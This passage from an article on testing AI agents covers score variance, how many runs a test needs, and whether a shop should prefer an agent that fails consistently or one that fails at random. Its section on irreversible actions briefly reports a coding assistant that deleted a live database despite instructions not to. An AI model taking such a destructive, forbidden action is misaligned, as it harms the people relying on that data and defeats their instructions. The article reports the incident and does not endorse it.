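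In one case study, Tanaka and Mahmood added two kinds of normalisation, which keep the numbers inside a neural network within limits. This narrowed the spread for PPO, but for SAC it mostly left the spread unchanged or widened it. The other two case studies compared algorithms.

| Algorithm | Test | Typical (median) score | Min-max IPR-90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Simulated movement | 28.9% | 29.3% |
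| SAC | Simulated movement | 26.4% | 19.9% |
| TD-MPC | Simulated movement | 39.8% | 12.0% |
| TD-MPC2 | Simulated movement | 40.7% | 18.2% |
| DQN | Five Atari games | 23.2% | 17.4% |
| Rainbow | Five Atari games | 56.7% | 14.3% |

TD-MPC had the smallest spread on the movement tasks, but the comparison covers only 21 of the 48. Tanaka and Mahmood left out every task on which at least one algorithm's 95th-percentile run scored below 200 out of 1,000, because runs that all fail have a small spread. TD-MPC fell below that level on 17 tasks. The algorithms also trained for different numbers of steps, from 500,000 for the two TD-MPC versions to 10 million for PPO, which may explain part of the difference in spread.

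DQN and Rainbow had a similar spread, but that hardly matters for choosing between them because a bad Rainbow run usually beat a good DQN run. Averaged over the five games, Rainbow's 5th-percentile score was 48.8% and DQN's 95th-percentile score was 28.4%.

Both tools need many runs, since with only five runs, the 5th and 95th percentiles are close to the lowest and highest scores. Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that this makes the tools less suitable for large language models, where each run is expensive. They say they don't rely on performance profiles because showing the spread on each task would require a separate curve for every combination of algorithm and task, and they had 59 tasks for PPO and SAC alone.

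### A minimum set of plots

Two plots are enough for most results, provided that the tester states the number of runs and what any error bars show.

| Type of result | First plot | Second plot |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Grid of tasks and runs, with the runs in order of time | Pass@k and pass^k against k |
| Graded score | Every score as a dot, with one column per task | Share of episodes above each score |
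| Normalised score that can exceed 1.0 | The same dots, with successes and failures in different colours | Share of episodes above each score, continued past 1.0 |
| Separately trained agents | Every training curve, with the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles highlighted | Final scores as dots, with one column per task |

The dots show whether graded scores differ between tasks or between runs of the same task, which the pooled curve can't show. The grid gives the same information for pass-or-fail results.

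## How many runs are needed

The number of runs a tester needs depends on the question. Two passes through the shop's 100 tasks are enough to tell the fixed-failure agent from the random-failure agent. It can take thousands of episodes to find out which of two similar agents has the higher average success rate, or to show that a serious failure is rare.

### The precision of an average

If a tester runs each of M tasks N times, the standard error of the average success rate is

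√[(between-task variance + within-task variance / N) / M]

A task's observed success rate can differ from the overall average because the task is unusually easy or hard, or because N runs give only a rough estimate of the agent's true chance of success on it. More runs per task reduce only the second error, while more tasks reduce both. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for three ways of dividing 500 episodes between tasks and runs per task.

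| | 500 tasks, 1 run each | 100 tasks, 5 runs each | 20 tasks, 25 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-failure agent | 2.0 | 4.6 | 10.2 |
| Mixed agent | 2.0 | 3.6 | 7.5 |
| Random-failure agent | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

For estimating the average, an episode on a new task is therefore at least as useful as another repeat. But someone has to write each new task and check its grading. If that work uses as much of the budget as c episodes, the best number of runs per task is √(c × within-task variance / between-task variance). For the mixed agent with c = 10, this is √(10 × 0.10/0.11), or about three.

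The formula applies when the agent will face new requests from the same pool. If the shop cares only about the tasks in the test, such as its nightly reports, the standard error excludes between-task variance and equals √[within-task variance / (N × M)].

In the simulation by Milletarì and Kundu described earlier, the standard error was 0.073 for new tasks and 0.020 for the same 20 tasks. Counting every run as a separate task gave 0.025, which is too low for new tasks and too high for the same 20. More runs on those 20 tasks would hardly have reduced the standard error for new tasks, since even an unlimited number would have left it at about 0.071.

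Treating repeated runs of the same task as independent can make an error bar too wide for a repeat of the same test and too narrow for a test on new tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports two sessions in which a small coding agent attempted each of 128 tasks four times. Across all eight attempts, the agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10. Treating the 512 runs in a session as independent gives a standard error of 1.75 points. For a repeat of the same test, the variation within tasks gives only 1.01 points, and the two sessions differed by 1.17 points. For new tasks, the formula above gives about 3.0 points.

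Repeated runs improve an estimate least when an agent's result on each task rarely changes. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed test for agents that operate a computer, GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 tasks five times each. It fully solved 42 tasks every time and two tasks in four of the five runs, and never fully solved the other six. Its average of 87.2% has a standard error of about 4.6 points as an estimate of its success rate on new tasks, compared with about 4.7 points if it had attempted each task once.

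Published error bars may show uncertainty about performance on a fixed set of tasks or on new tasks. *RecurSciBench* (2026) calculates its standard errors only from variation between repeated runs, so they apply to its fixed set of tasks. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) treats each task as one unit in the sample, which suits claims about new tasks.

Some tests have so few tasks that testers study each one separately. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents four scientific tasks and varied their instructions, time limit, model and other settings. They ran each of 432 combinations five times per task. On the three tasks in their main analysis, about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between runs of the same combination, even after excluding runs in which the agent made no real attempt. Five runs still left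 a wide 95% confidence interval for each combination's average. Such an interval usually extends about 1.24 standard deviations either side, because the tester must also estimate the standard deviation from the same five runs. With ten runs, it extends about 0.72.

### Telling two averages apart

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much a benchmark score varies when the same agent repeats the test. They ran three models in two harnesses and at two temperatures on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of 500 software faults from SWE-bench. Each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 episodes. The gap between a combination's lowest and highest score ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-32B in one harness averaged 23.9%, but its single runs scored from 21.4% to 26.4%.

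The standard deviation between passes ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At 1.5 points, two single passes by the same agent would differ by two points or more about a third of the time. A published two-point improvement based on one pass per agent is therefore weak evidence.

To plan a comparison, a tester chooses the smallest difference worth detecting, Δ, and two probabilities. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none. Power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ. If σ is the standard deviation between passes, each agent needs about

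2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ]²

passes, where 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. Bjarnason and colleagues used this formula to calculate the following numbers of passes per agent.

| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of passes required. At the median σ, detecting a two-point difference takes 4,500 episodes per agent, and a one-point difference takes 18,000.

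The nine passes recommended for detecting a two-point difference apply to a test with 500 tasks. A smaller test has a larger σ. On the shop's 100 tasks, the random-failure agent's score has a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so detecting a two-point difference between two such agents would take 83 passes each. The table also covers only differences on the tasks in the test. For one of the DeepSWE-preview agents, which averaged 34.4%, the reported spread implies that even with unlimited passes, the estimate of its success rate on new software faults would have a standard error of about 1.5 points.

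Suppose the shop wants to tell a 70% agent from a 73% agent, using a separate set of randomly chosen requests for each. Each agent then needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.73 × 0.27) / 0.03² ≈ 3,550

independent episodes. The calculation is the same for fixed-failure and random-failure agents, because each task gets only one run.

Running both agents on the same tasks usually reduces the number of tasks needed, because a hard task then lowers both scores. The tester subtracts one agent's result from the other's on each task and averages the differences. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that the variance of these differences is roughly p(1 − p), about half of what separate sets of tasks would give. With that variance, about 1,800 tasks would be enough. If the 73% agent always solves everything the fixed-failure agent solves, plus another 3% of tasks, about 250 would be enough.

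Averaging repeated runs on shared tasks can help further. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. If two models each solve about half of the problems, their scores must differ by about 11 percentage points to be significant when the comparison ignores that they answered the same problems. Comparing the results problem by problem lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. The gain is largest for similar models, such as two versions of the same one, because they tend to do poorly on the same problems.

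### Whether repeats agree

Checking agreement between repeats takes far fewer runs when agents are very different. When each agent attempts the shop's 100 tasks twice, the outcome changes on about 42 tasks (give or take five) for the random-failure agent, about 20 for the mixed agent and none for the fixed-failure agent. These 200 episodes per agent are enough to tell all three apart, but too few to distinguish a 70% average success rate from a 73% one.

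Telling apart two agents with similar consistency takes a larger test. Suppose each agent runs every task twice, and the two results differ on 20% of tasks for one agent and 25% for the other. Detecting that difference at the same significance and power takes about 1,100 tasks.

Two passes also don't identify which tasks are unstable, since even the random-failure agent gets the same result twice on 58% of them. Testers need more runs to list the dependable tasks, measure pass^5 or get a stable estimate of the intraclass correlation. Over Bjarnason and colleagues' ten passes, the DeepSWE-preview agent with the 34.4% average had a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^5 would have been about 0.5%.

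### Whether a rare failure is rare enough

Suppose the shop worries that an agent will occasionally send a refund to the wrong customer. The tester runs 300 episodes and it never happens. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 episodes without this error would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result therefore rules out rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but an agent that handles 10,000 requests a year could still misdirect close to 100 refunds.

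After n independent episodes without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. If the failure rate p is small, the chance of no failures in n episodes is about e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5% when np is about 3.

| Episodes without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
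| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One misdirected refund in 300 episodes raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%. The tester would need about 470 episodes with only that one failure to bring the limit back to 1%.

The rule requires independent episodes, and repeats of the same task may not be independent. If an agent misdirects refunds only on certain kinds of order, and does so every time, three passes through 100 tasks provide no more information than one. The upper limit for new requests is then 3% rather than 1%. Running all 300 episodes on one afternoon could similarly miss a failure that happens only when the order database is slow.

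A tester can find serious failures sooner by concentrating on risky tasks. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) tested this on 824 recorded trials of 70 airline scenarios from τ-bench. The method picks each trial using features of the scenario, the harm a failure would do, and the failures found so far. With 50 trials, it found 86% of the failures that perfect foresight could have found, weighted by harm, compared with 25% when the trials were spread evenly. This is a good way to find faults to repair, but the share of trials that fail is not the rate customers will see, because the method favors scenarios where the agent fails. The shop would still need a random sample of requests to estimate that rate.

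### Repeating only part of a test

A tester who can't run a large benchmark several times can run fewer of its tasks. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, used published results to work out how much of a benchmark is needed to tell which of two agents scored higher on the whole of it. Huang allowed the smaller test to be wrong in at most 5% of cases in each direction and inconclusive in at most 25%, and required the tasks to cover every part of the benchmark. AppWorld, a test of agents that use apps, needed 15% of its tasks, tau-bench needed 25% and SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection, didn't meet the criteria even with 95%. A test that meets these criteria reproduces the recorded result, which may itself be due to luck. When two agents are a point apart on SWE-bench Verified, another full run could reverse their order.

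The shop can check agreement with 130 episodes instead of 200 by running all 100 tasks once and repeating 30 of them chosen at random. About 13 of the 30 should change outcome for the random-failure agent, and none should for the fixed-failure agent.

Choosing the 30 tasks to repeat by their first result would bias the estimate. If the tester repeats only the failed tasks, the random-failure agent solves about 21 of its 30 failures on the second attempt, so 70% of the repeated tasks change outcome, compared with 42% if the tasks were selected at random. Counting the new successes raises the agent's score from 70% to 91%, which is its pass@2. Averaging the two runs of each repeated task still gives 80.5%, because tasks that succeeded by luck are not retested and keep their full score. The fixed-failure agent stays at 70% throughout, so repeating only the failures would make the less consistent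 agent appear better.

*Async-RBench* (2026), a test of agents that handle several jobs at once, forbids testers from rerunning an attempt because of a low score. They may rerun one only if a documented fault in the test equipment made it impossible to score, and the rerun replaces the faulty attempt.

A tester can still use early results to decide which tasks get more runs later, if the score calculation accounts for this. In *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) first run every task the same number of times. They then give every task at least one new run, with more going to tasks whose results seem to vary most. They average the results over all tasks separately for each stage, and combine the two averages using weights chosen before the test began. A task that gets more runs because of an unlucky first result therefore doesn't gain more influence on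 the score.

The best number of runs for a task is proportional to √[p(1 − p)], where p is the agent's success probability on it. A task that succeeds half the time should get more than twice as many runs as one that succeeds 95% of the time. If every p were known in advance, allocating runs this way would cut the variance of the mixed agent's average on a fixed test by 60%. It would not reduce the variance for the random-failure agent, because all its tasks are equally noisy.

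Real testers have to estimate p, so they gain less. Shen and colleagues reduced the variance by 12.8% with an average of eight runs per task and by 33.6% with an average of 64. At eight runs, adding more runs to every task was faster, because their method has to wait for the first stage to finish. They used mathematics, science and programming questions. Agent tests with only three or five runs per task would probably gain little.

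Evaluators can also use earlier results to choose which tasks to repeat. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, tested ways for GPT-6 Astra to control a simulated robot with two arms. The official test has 42 tasks and takes 2,100 episodes. They first ran one version of the agent through eight rounds, with objects laid out differently in each round. In later tests, they used four layouts for 23 tasks with erratic results and one layout for the other 19, for 111 episodes. Each task still counted equally within its group. They estimated that this reduced the standard deviation of the overall score from 4.8 points for a single round to 2.6, compared with 2.4 if they had used four layouts for every task, which would have taken 168 episodes.

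That estimate may be optimistic, because the 23 tasks were chosen using the same eight rounds. A different agent may also be erratic on tasks outside the 23. But eight rounds were a much better guide than the first alone. In a task where the robot swaps two T-shaped blocks, the agent failed in the first round at both low and medium reasoning effort, but succeeded in four of the eight rounds at each. Its overall score at medium effort was 42.4 in the first round and averaged 35.9 over all eight.

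## Which agent to trust in deployment

If a shop had to choose between the two refund agents, many managers would probably pick the fixed-failure agent, although both succeed 70% of the time. The case for it rests on four claims:

- Each customer meets the agent once, so she gets a single episode and not an average.
- If an agent always fails on the same tasks, its users can learn which ones and avoid them.
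- Random failures are expensive to catch, because someone has to check every result.
- An agent that was steady in tests will also be steady in use.

Rabanser and colleagues go further, drawing on aviation and nuclear power to argue that a system that fails in expected ways is better than one that fails rarely but unpredictably. As a general rule this is too strong, because almost any shop would be better off with an agent that failed at random on one refund in a thousand than with the one that always fails on gift-card orders. Aircraft and reactors often have a safe mode for when the system becomes too uncertain, but a shop with nobody to take over the gift-card orders gains little from knowing they will fail.

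### One episode per customer

Most refund customers meet the agent only once and have a 70% chance of success with either agent, so neither is better for them. Consistency matters to people who see many episodes, such as the manager, an auditor or a returning customer.

Failing on the same requests every time can help or hurt a shop with returning customers, depending on how many failures they tolerate. Suppose the shop has 100 customers, each with a different request that she repeats five times a year. The fixed-failure agent always helps 70 of them and never helps the other 30. If customers leave after two failures, the shop loses those 30 with the fixed-failure agent and about 47 with the random-failure agent. If they leave only after four failures, it still loses 30 with the fixed-failure agent but only about three with the random-failure agent.

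### Retries

Random failures take a lot of work to catch only if a person has to check the results. When software can check the results, a random failure is easier to deal with than one that happens every time, because another attempt may succeed.

Suppose the shop allows up to three attempts at each request, and a checker that never makes mistakes decides whether to retry. The random-failure agent fails three times in a row with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, so 97.3% of customers get the right result. With the fixed-failure agent, still only 70% do. It also uses more attempts, an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 per request compared with 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 = 1.39.

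Real checkers make mistakes, so suppose this one accepts 10% of wrong results, at random. In each attempt by the random-failure agent, the checker accepts a right result with probability 0.70, accepts a wrong one with probability 0.03, and rejects a wrong one with probability 0.27, which leads to another attempt. The agent makes an average of 1 + 0.27 + 0.27² ≈ 1.343 attempts, so it delivers a right result 0.70 × 1.343 = 94.0% of the time and a wrong one 0.03 × 1.343 = 4.0% of the time.

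| Up to three attempts | Random-failure agent | Fixed-failure agent |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker: right result | 97.3% | 70% |
| Perfect checker: no result | 2.7% | 30% |
| Checker that passes 10% of wrong results: right result | 94.0% | 70% |
| Same checker: wrong result | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| Same checker: no result | 2.0% | 21.9% |

The fixed-failure agent delivers twice as many wrong results because the checker has three chances to accept a wrong result on every request the agent can't solve. The probability that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. The agent can't solve 30% of requests, so 8.1% of all requests end in a wrong result. With ten attempts, that share would be 19.5%. A shop that retries an agent with fixed failures should therefore stop early.

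These figures assume that the checker's mistakes are independent. If the checker always accepts whatever the agent produces on the same 10% of tasks, and those tasks are unrelated to the agent's failures, both agents deliver 3% wrong results. A checker built on the same language model as the agent could be worse, because it may misread gift-card orders in the same way as the agent.

Without a checker, the shop can still compare attempts. Suppose the agent only drafts decisions to pay or refuse, and drafts each one twice. The random-failure agent's drafts are both right 49% of the time, both wrong 9% of the time, and in conflict 42% of the time. If staff decide the conflicts, the error rate on the remaining cases falls from 30% to 9/58, or about 16%, but staff must handle 42% of the requests. The fixed-failure agent's drafts never conflict, so its error rate stays at 30% however many drafts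 it makes.

An agent could also report how confident it is. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent for its confidence, then assessed calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches the success rate, and discrimination, which is whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures. A random-failure agent that always reported 70% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but the shop couldn't use its answers to find the failures. In their tests, recent models were noticeably better calibrated than older ones. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

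### Actions that can't be undone

Retrying works only if a failed attempt leaves no damage. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for banks and similar firms, sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, mostly by how hard they are to reverse. Writing a draft is fully reversible, a message to a customer is hard to take back, and a completed payment is irreversible. Deletions can be irreversible too. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

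A shop can often run the retries before the irreversible step. The agent drafts the refund, the checker compares the amount and the account with the order record, and the shop's software pays only if the checker accepts the draft. But some actions leave no time for this. In one of Hsu and colleagues' examples, a fraud system approves or declines card payments within milliseconds. The random-failure agent loses its advantage when it gets only one attempt and nothing can check that attempt first.

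### Sending known failures to people

If the shop knows in advance which requests the fixed-failure agent can't solve, it can send those to staff. Staff then handle 30% of the requests, and the agent makes no errors on the rest. Sending 30% of the random-failure agent's requests to staff helps much less, because the agent still fails on 30% of the remainder, or 21% of all requests.

The nightly reports are always the same, so a list of failed tasks is enough for them. For new customers, the shop needs a rule, such as sending every gift-card order to a person. Such rules are rarely perfect, but if this one sends staff 90% of the requests that the agent would fail and 5% of those it would solve, staff handle 30.5% of requests and the agent fails on about 4% of the rest. If the failures share no feature that anyone can see beforehand, no such rule exists, and the shop can't route new requests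 any better than with the random-failure agent.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people learn where a system fails. Workers in an online game decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI system called Marvin. Accepting the advice earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead press a button that supplied the correct answer but earned nothing. They could not judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

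With these payments, accepting Marvin's advice pays only if it is right more than 80% of the time. If an adviser had a 70% chance of being right on every object, accepting its advice would lose an average of 2 cents per object, so workers would do best to press the button every time. An adviser that always failed on the same 30% of objects would be worth an average of 2.8 cents per object to a worker who had learned which ones.

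Workers earned more when a single description, such as "red and square", covered all of Marvin's failures than when it took two. They generally earned less when the objects had more features. Bansal and colleagues also made the failures partly random. When Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects in the problem group and never outside it, workers still improved with practice. When it failed on 85% of the problem group and 15% of everything else, they hardly improved, and only about half of them chose correctly.

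This supports the claim that people can learn to avoid fixed failures, with some reservations. Random errors outside the problem group also cut the average gain from accepting advice on those cases from 4 cents to 1, so workers had less to gain by learning the pattern. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers as spam, which may make people look better at learning than they are. Even a simple pattern took time to learn. One worker needed about 45 rounds to work out that Marvin failed on all small circles, after first noticing only the red ones. She saw the result of each decision immediately, whereas refund staff may hear of a mistake weeks later.

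Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers choosing between two systems of similar accuracy pick the one whose errors are less random, and that they consider giving up a little accuracy to get less random errors. That advice suits work in which a person accepts or rejects a single recommendation, as in their game, where nobody could ask the AI to try again. The evidence is also limited. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI error.

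What people have learned about an agent can become wrong when the agent changes. Bansal and colleagues summarise an earlier study in which a more accurate update could make people and the system do worse together, because the new version failed on cases where people had learned to trust the system. Suppose an update lets the fixed-failure agent solve ten of the 30 gift-card tasks but makes it fail on five of the 70 tasks it used to solve. Its average success rate rises from 70% to 75%, but if staff still handle only the gift-card orders themselves, the agent's errors on the other 70 tasks rise from none to five.

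### Whether people stay alert

People may also stop checking an agent that seems steady. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied this with 40 people in a flight simulation. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. The share of faults the system caught stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant automation were substantially worse at noticing missed faults than those whose automation varied.

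*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more details of an experiment with this design and 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. In the constant group, the automation caught 14 of them (87.5%) for half the participants and nine (56.25%) for the other half. In the varying group, it switched between these two levels, so the automation averaged about 72% in both groups.

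After the fourth block, the group whose automation varied in reliability noticed more than 80% of the faults the automation missed, while the rate for the group with constant reliability stayed low. People whose automation always caught 56% of faults were not significantly more watchful than those whose automation always caught 87.5%. When the researchers switched the automation off completely for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but didn't catch up with the varying group.

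The experiment is not a good argument against consistent agents, because it didn't compare fixed failures with random ones. "Constant" referred to the share of faults that the automation missed, and participants weren't told which faults those would be. To them, the constant automation was more like the random-failure agent, and the varying automation was more like the clustered-failure agent, which has good and bad days. The result suggests that people stay more alert when reliability visibly rises and falls, but that is little reason to choose an agent whose performance varies in this way.

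Staff could also become complacent with the fixed-failure agent. Once they have taken over the gift-card orders, months of correct refunds on the rest give them little reason to keep checking, and they could easily miss new failures after an update. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could matter even with automation that is 99% reliable or better, though they didn't test this. Workload also matters. When participants only had to watch for faults, they were very efficient at noticing the ones that either kind of automation missed.

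Hsu and colleagues conclude from later research that people become slower and less engaged when they supervise a capable system. This research includes studies of how drivers take back control from automated cars. They suggest testing reviewers with an occasional proposal that is wrong but harmless, and using software to block it from taking effect. The share of these proposals that reviewers catch shows whether they are still paying attention.

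### One mistake, many customers

An agent that makes a consistent error makes it for every customer with the same request. Suppose the fixed-failure agent misreads the refund policy and refuses refunds to everyone whose parcel arrived late. If 1,000 customers request a refund for that reason, it wrongly refuses all of them, while the random-failure agent would refuse about 300.

But a consistent error is often easier to find and repair. The first few complaints would all concern late parcels, and the shop could correct the instructions or send those cases to staff before most of the 1,000 had written. The random-failure agent's 300 refusals would have no common cause to correct. The fixed-failure agent is the better choice here only if wrongly refused customers complain and somebody reads the complaints.

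Hsu and colleagues warn that when a bank builds many agents on a shared platform, a fault in the platform can appear in all of them at once. Each agent may look acceptable when tested alone, but the bank's risk lies in all of them failing together.

### From tests to use

The shop's customers won't use the exact wording of the test requests, and the shop's software won't always work. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents with reworded requests and software failures on 20 simulated tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta ran two types of agent on two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, with two attempts in each condition.

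Agents using Gemini succeeded in 96.9% of episodes with the original instructions. Their success rate fell to 88.1% when Gupta paraphrased the instructions, added irrelevant details and inserted corrections partway through. The reported rate was 84.0% when there were also tool faults, such as timeouts and incomplete replies. GPT-4o had similar results but cost about 82 times as much to run.

The simpler of the two agent types, which alternates between reasoning and acting, recovered from 38 of 47 faults. The other type, which also reviews its failures before trying again, recovered from 35 of 52. These counts are too small to show that the simpler design is better. Gupta also ranks the types of fault by the harm they did, but when three of them were each tested alone in 80 episodes, the number of successes ranged only from 75 (93.75%) to 79 (98.75%).

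The effect of wording is larger but might be limited to a few tasks. Each of the 20 tasks accounts for eight of the 160 episodes at each level of rewording, so the 14 additional failures could have come from two tasks. Both models are well behind current ones, though Rabanser and colleagues, who included models from 2026, found that the newest were generally only modestly better at handling paraphrases.

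Gupta advises developers to expect 70% to 80% success in real use from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. This is consistent with the test results, where success fell from 96.9% to 84.0%. The same proportional drop would take 90% to about 78%. But Gupta measured success under simulated faults, not in a deployed system, so this is a rule of thumb.

A fixed-failure agent can also behave like a random-failure agent in use if a small change in wording can turn a success into a failure. Such an agent always gives the same result for the same text, so it appears perfectly consistent when the shop repeats its 100 test messages word for word. But real customers describe the same cracked kettle in different words, and some get refunds while others don't, for no reason the manager can see. Sending the identical message again wouldn't help, though rewording it might. A shop that wants to rely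 on a list of known failures should therefore test several wordings of each request.

The mix of requests can also change. If gift-card orders rise from 30% to 45% of requests, the fixed-failure agent's success rate falls to 55%, or staff have to take 50% more cases, while the random-failure agent's success rate stays at 70%.

### Minimum results before deployment

Rabanser and colleagues hold agents that act alone to a higher standard than agents whose work a person reviews, but reviewers differ in how many errors they catch. Suppose two agents each handle 70% of refund requests correctly. If staff review every refund and catch 80% of the wrong ones, either agent leaves 6% of requests with an uncaught error. If staff approve almost everything and catch only 40%, that rises to 18%. Staff who know where the fixed-failure agent tends to fail can concentrate on those cases, but with the random-failure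 agent they have to check every case equally closely.

Hsu and colleagues therefore look at what reviewers do. An agent counts as working under human approval only if records show that reviewers take time over its proposals and sometimes edit or reject them. If reviewers accept everything automatically, as a shop's staff might, the agent counts as more autonomous under the draft standard, even if its official role is to assist them.

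The shop can then decide what an agent must achieve before it is used, based on how much autonomy it will have. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to real work. They also warn that developers could tune an agent to score well on such measures without fixing its faults, and that a good score doesn't prove an agent is safe.

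The draft standard for financial firms by Hsu and colleagues, dated September 2026, similarly uses minimum results, which it calls floors. Testers set the floors before the runs begin and report each measure separately rather than as part of one combined score. An agent that fails a safety floor doesn't get a certificate, however high its average. One floor for an agent that sorts alerts about possible financial crime is that it must not invent facts in its reports. The draft has no numerical minimums for success or consistency, and Hsu and colleagues have circulated it for comment, so it isn't yet an established rule.

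A firm still has to choose measures that suit the work. Suppose the refund shop requires an average of at least 65% and a pass^5 (the chance that all five attempts at a task succeed) of at least 60%. The fixed-failure agent meets both requirements, but the random-failure agent's pass^5 is only 17%. If the shop has a good checker and allows three attempts, it might instead require that at least 90% of requests succeed within three. Only the random-failure agent meets that requirement. In either case, the shop could also reject any agent that sends money to the wrong account even once.

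Approval should also expire. In Hsu and colleagues' two worked examples, the certificate lasts one month, or until the model, tools or controls change significantly. This limits how long a shop relies on old tests, but an agent can still deteriorate between tests, so it is still useful to repeat the original tasks occasionally.

### Matching the agent to the work

The table assumes that both agents have a 70% average and that their failures are equally harmful.

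| Deployment conditions | Preferable agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One-off requests in the same mix as the test, with no retries, checks or handovers | Either | Each customer has a 70% chance |
| A good automatic checker, and failed attempts do no damage | Random-failure | Three attempts raise success to as much as 97.3% |
| The shop can recognise the fixed failures in advance and has staff to take them | Fixed-failure | Staff take 30% of requests and the agent makes no errors on the rest |
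| Irreversible actions that nothing can check first | Fixed-failure, if staff take its known failures; otherwise neither | A retry comes too late |
| The same reports every night, all of which must be right | Fixed-failure, with staff doing the reports it can't | The remaining reports are right every night |
| A person reviews each result | Fixed-failure, if its failures follow a simple pattern | Reviewers can learn where to look, but need tests of their attention |
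| Many customers with the same request, and errors that stay hidden for a long time | Random-failure | No group of customers fails every time |
| A mix of requests that changes often, with no staff to take over | Random-failure | Its average doesn't depend on the mix |
| Wording or software that differs from the test | Undecided until the shop tests those changes | Consistency on identical requests may not carry over |
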